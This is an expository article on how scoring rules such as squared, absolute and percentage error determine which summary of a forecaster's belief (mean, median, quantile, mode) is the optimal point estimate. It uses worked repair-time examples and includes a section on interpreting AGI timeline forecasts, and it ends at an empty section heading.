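# Scoring rules and the bias of elicited numerical estimates

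## What it means to ask for one number

A point estimate is the single number a person reports for a quantity she does not know, such as the cost of a bridge, next year's inflation, or the date a project will finish. She normally thinks a range of values is possible, some likelier than others, and has to choose how to reduce that range to one number. In decision theory and statistics, the best choice depends on the penalty for each possible error. Once those penalties are set, one number usually has the lowest average penalty. If the penalties change, the best number can change too, even though she has learned nothing new about the quantity.

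A low estimate may come from a false belief, or the person may have a sound belief and report a low value from the range they thought plausible. The difference matters to anyone who wants to claim that estimates are biased.

### One belief, several numbers

Suppose an engineer has to say how many weeks a repair will take. She thinks there are five possible durations, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 58 weeks, each with probability 1/5. These probabilities make up her *subjective distribution*. "Subjective" means only that the probabilities are hers. Another engineer looking at the same machine might assign different ones, and either of them might be wrong.

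A *summary*, which statisticians also call a "functional", is a rule that turns a distribution into one number. The *mean* weights each value by its probability and adds the results, giving (10 + 12 + 16 + 24 + 58)/5 = 24 here. The *median* is the middle of the distribution, which is 16 because two durations are below it and two are above. The *mode* is the most probable value. Her belief has no single mode because all five values are equally probable. If she thought 12 weeks was slightly more likely than the others, the mode would be 12 and the median would still be 16.

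The gap between 16 and 24 comes from the last value. If the worst case were 108 weeks instead of 58, the mean would rise to 34 and the median would stay the same. A distribution like this, with a long tail of high values, is *right-skewed*. Durations and costs are often right-skewed because they cannot fall below zero but have no comparable upper limit. By contrast, a belief in which 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 weeks are equally likely is symmetric, and its mean and median are both 16. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) point out in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* that the mean, median and mode all coincide when a distribution is symmetric with a single peak. It then makes no difference which of them a forecaster reports, whereas under skew the choice can matter a lot.

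Both 16 and 24 weeks are valid summaries of the engineer's belief, and the right one to ask for depends on how the number will be used. A manager who takes 24 weeks for an even bet misunderstands her, since she thinks that three of the five possible durations are shorter and only one is longer. But if the manager budgets for fifty such repairs at 16 weeks each, the total will be 800 weeks of work, when her belief implies about 1,200.

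### Penalties and the optimal report

To say which number she should give, we need to know what happens when she is wrong. A *scoring function*, or loss function, states this. It assigns a penalty S(x, y) to the report x when the outcome turns out to be y, and lower is better. The statistician Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists four in common use. Suppose the engineer reports 16 and the repair takes 24 weeks:

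| Scoring function | Formula | Penalty for x = 16, y = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | 64 |
| Absolute error | \|x − y\| | 8 |
| Proportional error | \|x − y\| / y | 1/3 |
| Forecast-relative error | \|x − y\| / x | 1/2 |

She does not know the outcome when she makes her report, so she cannot know her penalty. She can work out her *expected penalty*, which is the average of the possible penalties, weighted by the probabilities she assigns to the outcomes. Under absolute error, if she reports 16, the five possible penalties are 6, 4, 0, 8 and 42, and their average is 12. If she reports 24, they are 14, 12, 8, 0 and 34, and their average is 13.6. So 16 is the better report, given her beliefs. Under squared error 24 is better, because the mean (24) minimises expected squared error, while the median (16) minimises expected absolute error.

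The *optimal report*, which decision theorists call the Bayes act, is the number with the lowest expected penalty under the person's own distribution. In symbols, it is the x that minimises E[S(x, Y)], where S is the penalty, Y is the unknown outcome and E is the expectation under that distribution. There can be more than one optimal report. For example, with an even number of equally likely values, every number between the middle two minimises expected absolute error. Gneiting notes that multiplying every penalty by the same positive constant leaves the optimal report unchanged. An engineer who pays a fine for each week of error, and cares only about the expected fine, should therefore report the same number whether the fine is a hundred euros or a thousand.

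The optimal report is only the best that someone with these beliefs can do under this penalty. It will be a bad estimate if those beliefs are badly wrong, and real people may not report it.

The penalties discussed so far apply to a single number. The engineer could instead report her whole distribution, the five durations with their probabilities, and a *scoring rule* would score it against the outcome. The rule is *proper* if her expected score is best when she reports the distribution she actually believes. A scoring rule differs from a scoring function, which scores a single number against the outcome. Gneiting complains that earlier writers failed to distinguish the two terms.

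A penalty for single numbers can also score a reported distribution if it is applied to a summary of that distribution, such as squared error applied to the mean. Gneiting proves that this kind of construction always gives a proper scoring rule, provided the penalty suits the summary. Under a proper rule, the engineer can't improve her expected score by misreporting her beliefs, but some false reports may score just as well. Here, she does no worse in expectation by claiming to be certain of 24 weeks than by reporting her five values, because both distributions have the same mean. A strictly proper rule would give every false report a worse expected score than the honest one.

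### When nobody says what "best" means

Gneiting's view is that forecasts ought to be distributions. People still ask for single numbers out of habit and because decisions, markets and reporting requirements call for them, but they rarely say how errors will be penalized or which summary of the distribution they want. The New York Federal Reserve, for instance, has asked workers "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" Dimitriadis and colleagues observe that the mean, the median and the mode would each be a reasonable answer.

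The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, state the difficulty in a passage that Gneiting quotes at length. Surveys ask forecasters to predict an outcome, or to give their "best prediction", "without definition of the word 'best.'" Users of the answers sometimes presume that they are means. But nobody asked for means, and the forecasters may be reporting medians or modes instead. Others, for whom errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other, may report a *quantile*, a value that the outcome has some chosen probability of not exceeding. (The median is the 50% quantile.)

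So two forecasters with identical beliefs can give different answers to the same question and both answer it correctly. Forecasters who believe different things can also give the same answer, which is more troublesome.

### Three things called bias

People use the word "bias" for at least three distinct facts about an estimate.

Suppose the engineer's distribution is exactly right, so that over many repairs of this sort the five durations occur equally often. If she reports the median, 16 weeks, her reports will fall short of the outcomes by 8 weeks on average, and a statistician who defines bias as average error will call them biased. The shortfall arises because she reports the median while the statistician compares her reports with the mean, not because she is wrong about how long repairs take.

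A second engineer makes an **error of belief** by underestimating every possible duration by a third. The true possibilities are 10, 12, 16, 24 and 58 weeks, but she thinks they are roughly 6.7, 8, 10.7, 16 and 38.7. Her distribution is itself too low, and choosing a different summary of it doesn't correct that.

The estimate was 24 weeks, and the repair takes 58. A single miss of that size is compatible with a correct belief and an honest report of its mean, though newspapers and disappointed clients often call it bias. In this example, a forecaster who has the right belief and always reports its mean will be exactly right only one time in five.

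The misses for the two reports, when the durations really are equally likely, look like this:

| Outcome (weeks) | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 58 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus a report of 16 | −6 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 42 | 8 |
| Outcome minus a report of 24 | −14 | −12 | −8 | 0 | 34 | 0 |

If the repair takes 12 weeks, the report of 24 looks far too high. If it takes 58 weeks, both reports look far too low. The 8 and 0 in the last column are averages, so a single outcome cannot show the difference between them.

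The outcomes in the example have a standard deviation of about 17.7 weeks, so the average miss over n independent repairs has a standard error of about 17.7/√n weeks. An average shortfall of 8 weeks reaches two standard errors at around 20 repairs. Even then, on a rough calculation, a conventional test would fail to detect the shortfall about half the time.

The reported numbers alone are not enough to identify the cause of a bias, either. The second engineer believes every duration is a third shorter than it is, so the mean of her distribution is 16 weeks. If she reports means, she gives the same estimate as the first engineer, who reports the median of a correct belief. Both fall short by 8 weeks on average. Their records would be identical even after a thousand repairs of the same kind, so nobody could tell from them that the second engineer needs better information and the first needs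 only a clearer question.

Forecasts for different kinds of job can distinguish the two engineers. If both forecast repairs that take 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 weeks with equal frequency, the first reports the median, 16, and her errors average zero because the distribution is symmetric. The second still takes a third off every estimate and reports about 10.7, which is too low for four repairs out of five. This inference assumes that each engineer keeps the same habit from one kind of job to the next. Some such assumption is unavoidable for events that happen only once, because the only way to get many outcomes is to pool forecasts of different things.

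In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) develop methods for recovering the summary a forecaster reports, such as the mean or median, from a series of forecasts and outcomes. They note that the mean and the median cannot be told apart if every distribution in the series is symmetric. They add that such a series can reveal at most the summary, not the exact penalty, because many different penalties have the same optimal report.

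Their simulations indicate roughly how much data a fine-grained answer needs. They generated forecasters who report a quantile whose level shifts with the latest observation, in one of three patterns, and tested whether the record could rule out a wrong pattern. With 100 forecasts, the test rejected the wrong pattern in 9% to 68% of runs, depending on which patterns they compared; it should reject a correct pattern in 10%. With 1,000 forecasts, the range was 39% to 100%. Telling a mean from a median in strongly skewed data is easier. But the method also assumes that the forecaster's beliefs are right given some body of information, so it leaves out much of what one would want to know about errors of belief.

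Real forecasters seldom leave records that long. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) studied predictions of US output growth from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. They kept the 108 people who had taken part in at least 20 quarters, 90 of whom had predicted too little growth on average. Under the usual assumption that forecasters minimise squared error, tests rejected rationality for close to 30% of them. When the economists allowed overprediction and underprediction to be penalised differently, the rejection rate dropped to about 5%, the rate expected by chance if all the forecasters were rational. On this reading, most of them had sound beliefs and lowered their numbers because the penalty for predicting too much growth was larger.

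That reading may be right, but the same paper gives two reasons for caution. In the standard tests, a lopsided penalty and poor use of information can produce identical results, and they can even cancel out, so that a forecaster with both passes. Tests that allow for lopsided penalties are also probably weak with so few forecasts per person. A weak test rejects few people whether or not they are rational, so the drop to 5% is weaker evidence of rationality than it seems.

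Asking a person for her distribution as well as her number is a more direct way to find out which summary she has reported, and it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for both, and Engelberg and colleagues used it to compare the two. This kind of comparison can show that an engineer who says "16 weeks" has given the median of her stated belief, but outcomes are still needed to judge how good that belief is.

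## Squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median

The engineer's best report is the mean, 24 weeks, under squared error and the median, 16 weeks, under absolute error. The derivations below show why, and why the length of the worst case affects only the mean.

### Squared error

Write x for the report and Y for the unknown duration. Multiplying out the square gives the expected penalty:

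E[(x − Y)²] = x² − 2x·E[Y] + E[Y²]

Here E[Y] is the mean of her distribution and E[Y²] is the mean of the squared durations. Neither depends on what she reports. The derivative with respect to x, which is the rate at which the expected penalty changes as she raises her report, is therefore

2x − 2E[Y].

This is negative when x is below the mean, zero at the mean and positive above it. The expected penalty falls until her report reaches the mean and rises after that, so the mean is the only optimal report.

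The same expression equals the variance of Y plus (x − E[Y])². The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, and it is 312 for the five durations. Her average penalty is therefore 312 if she reports the mean, 24 weeks, and 312 + 64 = 376 if she reports 16, which is 8 weeks from the mean. No report can bring the average penalty below 312, because that part comes from her uncertainty about the repair.

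As she raises her report x, the penalty for an outcome y changes at the rate 2(x − y). The worst case has so much influence because outcomes far from the report have a larger effect than outcomes near it. At 24 weeks these effects cancel, because the three shorter durations lie 14, 12 and 8 weeks below the report, 34 in all, and the longest lies 34 weeks above it.

### Absolute error

Suppose she starts with a low report and raises it by a small step δ, too small to pass any of the possible durations. Every outcome at or below her report is now δ further away and every outcome above it is δ closer. Her expected penalty changes by

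δ·P(Y ≤ x) − δ·P(Y > x) = δ·(2·P(Y ≤ x) − 1).

Raising her report slightly reduces the expected absolute error as long as less than half the probability lies at or below the report. Beyond that point, raising it increases the expected error, so the best report is the median.

If she estimates 10 weeks, her average absolute error across the five durations is 14 weeks. Raising the estimate from 10 to 12 moves it away from one duration and towards four, so each added week lowers the average error by (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and the average falls to 12.8. From 12 to 16 the estimate moves away from two durations and towards three, so each week lowers the average by only 0.2, and it falls to 12. From 16 to 24 the estimate moves away from three durations and towards two, so each week raises the average by 0.2, and it rises to 13.6.

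Raising a report of 16 weeks by one week reduces the absolute error by one week, whether the outcome is 58 weeks or 108. The reduction doesn't depend on how far the outcome is above the report, which is why the median doesn't change when the worst case gets worse.

### When one direction costs more

The engineer's client needs a substitute machine during the repair and books it in advance for the number of weeks the engineer reports. If the repair finishes early, each unused week wastes 1,000 euros. If it runs late, each extra week costs 3,000 euros in emergency hire. Underestimating by a week now costs three times as much as overestimating by a week.

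The step argument still works, with different prices on the two sides. Let u be the cost of each week of underestimation and o the cost of each week of overestimation. A small increase δ in the report adds o·δ if the outcome is at or below it and saves u·δ if the outcome is above it. She should keep going up until the two balance:

o·P(Y ≤ x) = u·P(Y > x), which gives P(Y ≤ x) = u/(u + o).

With u = 3 and o = 1 the answer is 3/4, so the optimal report is the 75th percentile. In her belief, 60% of the probability lies at or below 16 weeks and 80% at or below 24, so the 75th percentile is 24 weeks. The average penalties for each of the five durations confirm this:

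| Report (weeks) | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 508 | 456 | 376 | **312** | 1,468 |
| Average absolute error | 14 | 12.8 | **12** | 13.6 | 34 |
| Average cost, underestimates three times as expensive (thousand euros) | 42 | 37.6 | 32 | **27.2** | 34 |

The mean is also 24, but only by coincidence. If the worst case were 108 weeks, the mean would be 34 and the 75th percentile would still be 24. The quantile she should report depends on the ratio of the costs. At four to one, 24 and 58 weeks have the same expected cost, and at five to one she should report 58.

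Statisticians usually write this penalty in terms of the quantile's level, α, so that each unit of underestimation adds α and each unit of overestimation adds 1 − α. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, give "pinball loss" as one of its names. When α = 1/2, the penalty is half the ordinary absolute error.

Squared errors can also be weighted unequally. The optimal report is then what statisticians call an *expectile*, which Gneiting describes, rather than a quantile. It is the point where the weighted distances on the two sides balance. If the engineer's squared underestimates count three times as much as her squared overestimates, her expectile is about 33.7 weeks, and it rises if the worst case gets worse. A forecaster's number therefore depends on how fast the penalty grows with the size of the miss, as well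 as on her dread of underestimating.

### A prize for being right

If a newspaper competition pays out only for the exact answer, the chance of winning is the probability of the value entered. The best entry is therefore the most probable value, the mode. If five durations are equally likely, each is an equally good entry.

This works when the possible values are separate and can be listed. For a continuous quantity, such as a repair time measured to the second, every exact value normally has probability zero, so no entry has any chance of winning. The organisers would instead have to pay for entries within some distance c of the outcome. Gneiting shows that the optimal report is then the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability, and he defines the mode as the limit of that midpoint as c shrinks to zero.

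The size of c can matter a lot. If the engineer wins for coming within 3 weeks, her best entry is 13, the only number within 3 weeks of 10, 12 and 16, even though she is certain that the repair will not take 13 weeks. Gneiting also quotes a more generous standard, from a paper on survival times by Henderson, Jones and Stare, which counts a prediction as reasonably accurate if the outcome is between half and twice the number given. By that standard, every report from 12 to 20 weeks covers the same four durations, so the prize gives her no reason to prefer one of them.

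In 2010 Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether any penalty makes the mode of a continuous quantity exactly optimal, rather than only in the limit. Fissler and colleagues, citing later work, report that in general none does. For categories, the exact-hit penalty makes the mode exactly optimal.

### Changing the units

People can measure a repair in weeks, days or repairs per week, and many analysts take the logarithm of a duration or a price to shorten a long right tail. Changing the scale doesn't change a person's belief about the repair, but it can change the duration that the mean of that belief corresponds to.

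Going from weeks to days is harmless. Every duration becomes seven times larger, and so do the mean and the median. Logarithms are different, because they compress large values more than small ones. Suppose the engineer's penalty is the squared error of the logs, (ln x − ln Y)². By the first derivation, the best choice of ln x is the mean of ln Y, so her optimal report is

x = exp(E[ln Y]).

This is the *geometric mean*. For five equally likely values it is the fifth root of their product, which for her durations is about 19.3 weeks. Averaging in logs and converting back to weeks gives less than the ordinary mean, here 24 weeks, whenever the belief has any spread. Averaging rates gives an even lower estimate. Her five durations correspond to rates of 1/10, 1/12, 1/16, 1/24 and 1/58 of a repair per week, and the average rate corresponds to a repair of about 16.4 weeks.

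The median is 16 weeks in every case. Taking logs keeps the durations in the same order, so the same one is in the middle. This is true of any quantile and any conversion that preserves order. A conversion that reverses the order, such as from durations to speeds, turns the 75th percentile into the 25th, but the median duration still converts to the median speed.

A convenient model for such quantities is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If the quantity has median m, its geometric mean is also m, because the bell curve is symmetric and so the logs have the same mean and median. The ordinary mean is m·exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logs. This is 13% above the median when σ is 0.5 and 65% above it when σ is 1. The mode is m·exp(−σ²), well below both. The mode also depends on the scale, since the most probable value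 of the logarithm, converted back, is m.

In the section *Transformations and adjustments* of their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos warn that a forecast made on a transformed scale and converted back will usually be the median, provided the distribution on the transformed scale is symmetric. The median is often good enough, but not for adding up regional sales forecasts into a national one. *Identifying and overcoming transformation bias in forecasting models* describes a set of sales models that persistently forecast too little. Their errors averaged close to zero in log units, and the shortfall appeared when the analysts converted the same output back to units sold, without refitting the models. A person who thinks in orders of magnitude and reports the middle of her range could make the same kind of low estimate without any mistaken belief about the quantity.

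### Long tails and events that may never happen

Some distributions have no finite mean. Suppose a delay lasts at least a week, and the chance that it lasts more than t weeks is 1/t. The median is 2 weeks, since the chance of exceeding 2 is one half, but the mean is infinite. Counting every delay longer than 100 weeks as exactly 100 makes the mean about 5.6 weeks. Raising the limit to 10,000 weeks makes it about 10.2. So a mean quoted for such a belief depends mostly on where the tail was cut off.

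The median can still be the best report under absolute error when the mean is infinite, if reports are compared with one another. Every report then has an infinite expected absolute error, but the differences between reports have finite expectations. For example, the penalties for reports of 2 and 3 weeks never differ by more than one week, so their expected difference is finite. Gneiting gives a version of this comparison that subtracts |Y| from every penalty, so the result for the median does not require any average to be finite.

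The problem is sharper for dates, because the event may never happen. In the LessWrong post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, Koby Lewis (2026) discusses people who say they have a "two-year timeline" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). His first instinct was to take that number as the mean of the speaker's distribution. But anyone who gives even a 1% chance to AGI never arriving has no finite mean. The mean is infinite if "never" counts as an infinitely late date, and undefined if it counts as no date at all.

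Lewis offers two other readings of the number. It might be a *conditional mean*, the average date over only those cases in which the event happens. Or it might be a *median*, the date by which the event is more likely than not to have happened, or some other percentile. He guesses that most people mean the median, because sources that define their terms commonly use it. His examples are the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. He also allows that some speakers have no particular summary in mind.

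Quoted alone, the conditional mean can make an outlook seem better when it has got worse. Suppose the engineer learns that in the worst case the machine cannot be fixed at all, so "58 weeks" becomes "never". Her median is still 16 weeks, but the conditional mean now averages only 10, 12, 16 and 24, so it falls from 24 weeks to 15.5. Whoever uses it needs to give the probability of "never" as well, and Lewis recommends mentioning that probability whenever it is more than negligible.

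Even the median date is finite only if the forecaster gives the event a better than even chance of ever happening. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date, but she can still name the date by which she gives it a 20% chance of arriving.

A commenter on Lewis's post said that he usually thinks in terms of the mode, and that this makes timelines appear shorter. How much shorter depends on the skew. Take a lognormal belief about the number of years until some event, with a median of 10 and σ = 1. The mode is about 3.7 years and the mean about 16.5. Three people who share this belief could therefore report timelines of four, ten and sixteen years and think they disagree.

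Newspapers seem to have made this mistake with forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a post by the group, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared the group's old modal dates with its new medians, and so overstated how far its views had moved.

Quantiles avoid much of this trouble, because a forecaster can give them without deciding what the far tail looks like. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It gives no date for the remaining 25%. One of the blogger's reasons for that remainder is a leftover doubt that he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", which can justify a probability but hardly a particular year. If the cases after 2045 averaged 2100 instead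 of 2060, the mean would be ten years later, but his three published dates would not change.

### Which summary to want

The mean is the right summary when the number will go into a sum. If a repair costs a fixed amount per week, its expected cost is that amount times the mean duration. The expected cost of many repairs is the sum of their expected costs, even if the repairs affect one another.

Medians do not add up in this way. If two independent repairs each have the engineer's five possible durations, each has a median of 16 weeks, but the median of their total is 36 weeks, not 32, because one long repair is enough to make the total long and there are two chances of getting one. The mean of the total is exactly 48 weeks. For fifty repairs, the median of the total is within a few weeks of its mean, and the sum of the medians is about a third below both. So even somebody who wants a median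 for the whole programme cannot get it by adding the medians of its parts.

Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, works through a similar example for two products with the same right-skewed distribution of demand. Each has a mean of 2 units and a median of about 1.678. The medians sum to 3.356, but the median of total demand is 3.672 if the two demands are independent, about 3.42 if they are strongly positively correlated, and about 3.83 if they are negatively correlated. The mean of the total is 4 in all three cases. A common requirement in business forecasting is that forecasts for the parts add up to the forecast for the whole. Kolassa argues that this requirement makes sense for forecasts judged by squared error, but generally not for those judged by absolute error unless the distributions are symmetric.

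The mean and median of insurance claims can differ widely. Fissler and colleagues use the mean to model the cost of workers' compensation claims, because it helps set premiums and because the means of single claims add up to the expected cost of a whole portfolio. The first ten claims they list range from about 100 to about 129,000, with a mean of roughly 17,500 and a median of roughly 1,900. An insurer that charged the median for each of these claims would collect about a tenth of what it paid out.

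A wild guess about the worst case cannot distort the median, which is useful when the worst case is a guess and little depends on it. When most of the money is in the tail, as with those claims, the median leaves out most of what the insurer needs to know because it ignores the size of the tail. The same problem arises in stock control. Suppose a shop sells no units of a spare part on 70% of days and ten units on the rest. The median is zero, and a forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 3 units, against 4.2 for a forecast of the mean, 3. *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) observes that for intermittent demand of this kind a forecast of zero will always be among the most accurate by absolute error. A manager who picks the forecasting method with the lowest absolute error may therefore pick one whose forecasts would lead the shop to stock nothing.

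For dates and deadlines, it is usually better to ask for a quantile. The median is the date by which the event becomes more likely than not to have happened. A client who has to promise delivery will want more assurance, such as the 75th or 90th percentile, which gives her a 75% or 90% chance of delivering on time. If each week late costs her a fixed amount u and each week early a fixed amount o, she minimizes her expected cost by promising the date at the u/(u + o) quantile.

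Some decisions require a probability rather than a mean or median. If the engineer's contract imposes a single fixed fine for any repair that takes longer than 20 weeks, her expected fine is the fine multiplied by 2/5, the probability of exceeding 20 weeks. Neither the mean nor the median gives that probability, so a client who wants to know about the fine should ask for it directly.

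## Proportional error and why it favours low estimates

So far, the engineer's penalties have depended on how many weeks her forecast missed by. This makes forecasts of different sizes hard to compare, because a four-week miss matters far more for a ten-week repair than for a ten-year one. Many businesses therefore divide each miss by the outcome to get the *proportional error*, |x − y| / y. Its average over many forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. Proportional error has no units, so a manager can average it across products as different as locomotives and light bulbs. But scoring forecasts this way also gives a forecaster with sound beliefs a reason to report a number below the middle of her range.

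### No limit on overestimates

The lowest possible estimate of a positive quantity is zero, which is always wrong by 100%, while overestimates can be wrong by any percentage. If the engineer reports 10 weeks and the repair takes 58, her proportional error is 83%. If she reports 58 and it takes 10, the error is 480%, although she is out by 48 weeks in both cases. An estimate k times too high has a proportional error of k − 1, and an estimate k times too low has one of 1 − 1/k. For a factor of two, the errors are 100% and 50%, and for a factor of ten, they are 900% and 90%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a review of error measures, describes the asymmetry as a change in the percentage error when the forecast and the outcome are swapped.

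For a known outcome, though, the penalty is symmetric. If the repair took 16 weeks, reports of 12 and 20 are both off by 25%. The rule favours low estimates because she has to report before she knows the outcome. Suppose she says 16. If the repair takes 12 weeks, her error is 4/12, or 33%. If it takes 20 weeks, her error is 4/20, or 20%. The overestimate is penalised more because the same four-week error is divided by a smaller outcome.

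### Reweighting the belief

The step argument for absolute error works here too, except that a week of error now adds 1/y to the penalty instead of 1. The engineer still raises her report until the two sides balance, but she now weights the probability of each outcome y by 1/y. This is the same as rescaling the weighted probabilities so that they add up to one and reporting the median of the resulting distribution. West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, gives the same rule and notes that this median is lower than the ordinary one.

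Her five durations each start with a probability of 20%. The table shows their weights after the adjustment and the average penalty for reporting each one. The last two rows are for forecast-relative error, |x − y| / x, which divides by the forecast instead.

| Duration (weeks) | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after multiplying by 1/y | 32.8% | 27.3% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
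| Average proportional error if she reports it | 39% | **35%** | 40% | 70% | 254% |
| Weight after multiplying by y | 8.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 48.3% |
| Average forecast-relative error if she reports it | 140% | 107% | 75% | **57%** | 59% |

Under proportional error, 10 and 12 weeks together carry about 60% of the weight, so her best report is 12 weeks. She thinks 58 weeks is as likely as any other duration, but it carries less than 6% of the weight because missing it by a week counts as an error of only 1/58.

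Dividing by the forecast instead favours high estimates. Her expected penalty becomes her average absolute error divided by her report. At 16 weeks, that is 12/16, or 75%. At 24 weeks, her average absolute error rises to 13.6 weeks, but dividing it by 24 gives 57%. Her best report is 24 weeks, the median of her distribution after multiplying the probability of each outcome y by y.

That second reweighting is less obvious, because the outcome no longer appears in the divisor. We can see it by writing the penalty as y·|1/x − 1/y|, which is the absolute difference between two rates, in repairs per week, multiplied by the duration y. The median rate corresponds to the median duration, so only the factor y shifts the best estimate away from the median.

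The direction of the bias depends on how she expresses the quantity, because proportional error favours low numbers and a low rate means a long repair. By the same algebra, if she forecasts repairs per week instead of weeks per repair, the proportional error of her rate equals the forecast-relative error of the matching duration. Her best rate is then 1/24 of a repair per week, or one repair every 24 weeks.

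Gneiting puts both penalties in a single family:

S_β(x, y) = |1 − (y/x)^β|, with β ≠ 0.

Setting β = −1 gives proportional error, and β = 1 gives forecast-relative error. If the person's belief about Y has density f, the optimal report is the median of the distribution with density proportional to y^β·f(y), provided that the average of Y^β is finite. This is called the *β-median*, and it becomes the ordinary median as β approaches zero.

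This follows from a more general theorem. If any penalty is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the optimal report is the same kind of summary as before, but of the reweighted distribution. For instance, dividing squared error by y² gives squared proportional error, and the best report is then a reweighted mean, E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²], a formula Park and Stefanski derived in 1998. For the engineer, this is about 13.3 weeks, while the ordinary mean is 24.

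These effects do not require a skewed belief. For the symmetric jobs, with 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 weeks equally likely, the best report is still 12 under proportional error and 20 under forecast-relative error. An engineer with correct beliefs whose bonus depends on proportional error would underestimate even these jobs by 4 weeks on average, and her record would look as if her beliefs were wrong.

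The rule can also fail when the outcome may be close to zero. Suppose she thinks a delay could be anything from zero to ten weeks, all equally likely. The weights 1/y then grow without limit as y approaches zero, and every positive report has an infinite expected proportional error. A report of zero has an error of 100% however long the delay is, so zero is the best report under this rule. Gneiting finds a similar case in a simulation of asset prices and remarks that a prudent forecaster would issue some very small positive number.

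### The lognormal case

With a lognormal belief all these answers have simple formulas. Write u for the logarithm of the outcome and μ for ln m, the centre of its bell curve. Multiplying the density by y^β adds βu to the exponent, and completing the square gives

βu − (u − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(u − μ − βσ²)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

The bell curve shifts by βσ² and keeps its width. Its new midpoint, converted back from logs, is m·exp(βσ²). The best report is therefore m·exp(−σ²) under proportional error (β = −1) and m·exp(σ²) under forecast-relative error (β = 1). The table shows the best reports for a median of 16 weeks.

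| Penalty | Optimal report | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared proportional error | m·exp(−1.5σ²) | 6.1 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| Proportional error | m·exp(−σ²) | 8.4 | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| Absolute error | m | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Squared error | m·exp(σ²/2) | 22.0 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Forecast-relative error | m·exp(σ²) | 30.3 | 18.8 | 16.7 |

With a σ of 0.8, the estimator is quite unsure and gives an 80% chance to the range from about 6 to 45 weeks. The five penalties then spread her answers from 6 weeks to 30. With a σ of 0.2, the same 80% range is about 12 to 21 weeks, and the answers all lie within two weeks of each other. The spread shrinks so fast because the logarithm of the ratio between any two answers is proportional to the square of σ, so halving σ cuts that logarithm to a quarter.

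She also gains less by lowering her estimate when σ is small. When σ is 0.8, the expected proportional error is 58% if she reports 8.4 weeks, 79% if she reports the median and 115% if she reports the mean, which is worse than the 100% she would get by always reporting zero. When σ is 0.2, the corresponding errors are 15.9%, 16.2% and 16.6%, and those differences are probably too small to make anyone change a forecast. So the choice of penalty matters a great deal for a first-of-its-kind project but little for a supermarket's weekly milk sales, where forecasts are usually close.

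The best report under proportional error, m·exp(−σ²), is also the mode of the lognormal distribution. This is because the density of Y at a value y equals the density of its logarithm multiplied by 1/y, the same factor that proportional error introduces. Plotting the density of Y against ln y therefore gives the same shifted bell curve. The mode of Y is at the curve's peak and the best report is at its midpoint, which are the same point on a bell curve.

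Such an estimate will prove too low more often than a client may expect. The probability that the outcome exceeds m·exp(−σ²) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than σ. For σ = 0.8 this is 79%, so an engineer who reports the single most likely duration will overrun on almost four jobs in five, even if the engineer's beliefs are exactly right.

### Who uses percentage error

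Gneiting collected four surveys of how businesses and other organisations evaluate forecasts. In the first, published in 1982, 9% of respondents used percentage error, 19% absolute error and 27% squared error. In the surveys from 1995, 2006 and 2007, percentage error was the most common of the three, used by 52%, 45% and 44% of respondents, while squared error had fallen to 10% or less. Gneiting suggests that businesses like percentage error because they mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which are never negative.

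Academic use of percentage error varied by field. Among papers from 2008 that scored forecasts, he counted 8 out of 32 in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that used it, and 2 out of 63 in *Monthly Weather Review*. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, note that percentage error is common in influenza forecasting and call the summary it rewards "nonstandard and rather exotic".

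These counts are old, and good recent ones are harder to find. Blue Yonder, a software vendor that wants companies to drop the measure, cites a 2018 Gartner survey in its blog post *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*. In that survey, MAPE was the most popular metric in sales and operations planning. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) still evaluates its forecasts by percentage error, alongside absolute error and root mean squared error.

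That paper also describes how people handle outcomes that may be zero. They divide by the larger of y and a small constant ε, which avoids dividing by zero but worsens the bias towards low estimates. If a shop uses ε = 0.01 and sells none of a spare part one day, a forecast of one unit counts as an error of 10,000%. A few days like that will dominate the average error, so the safest forecast for a slow-selling part is again zero.

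### The case against it

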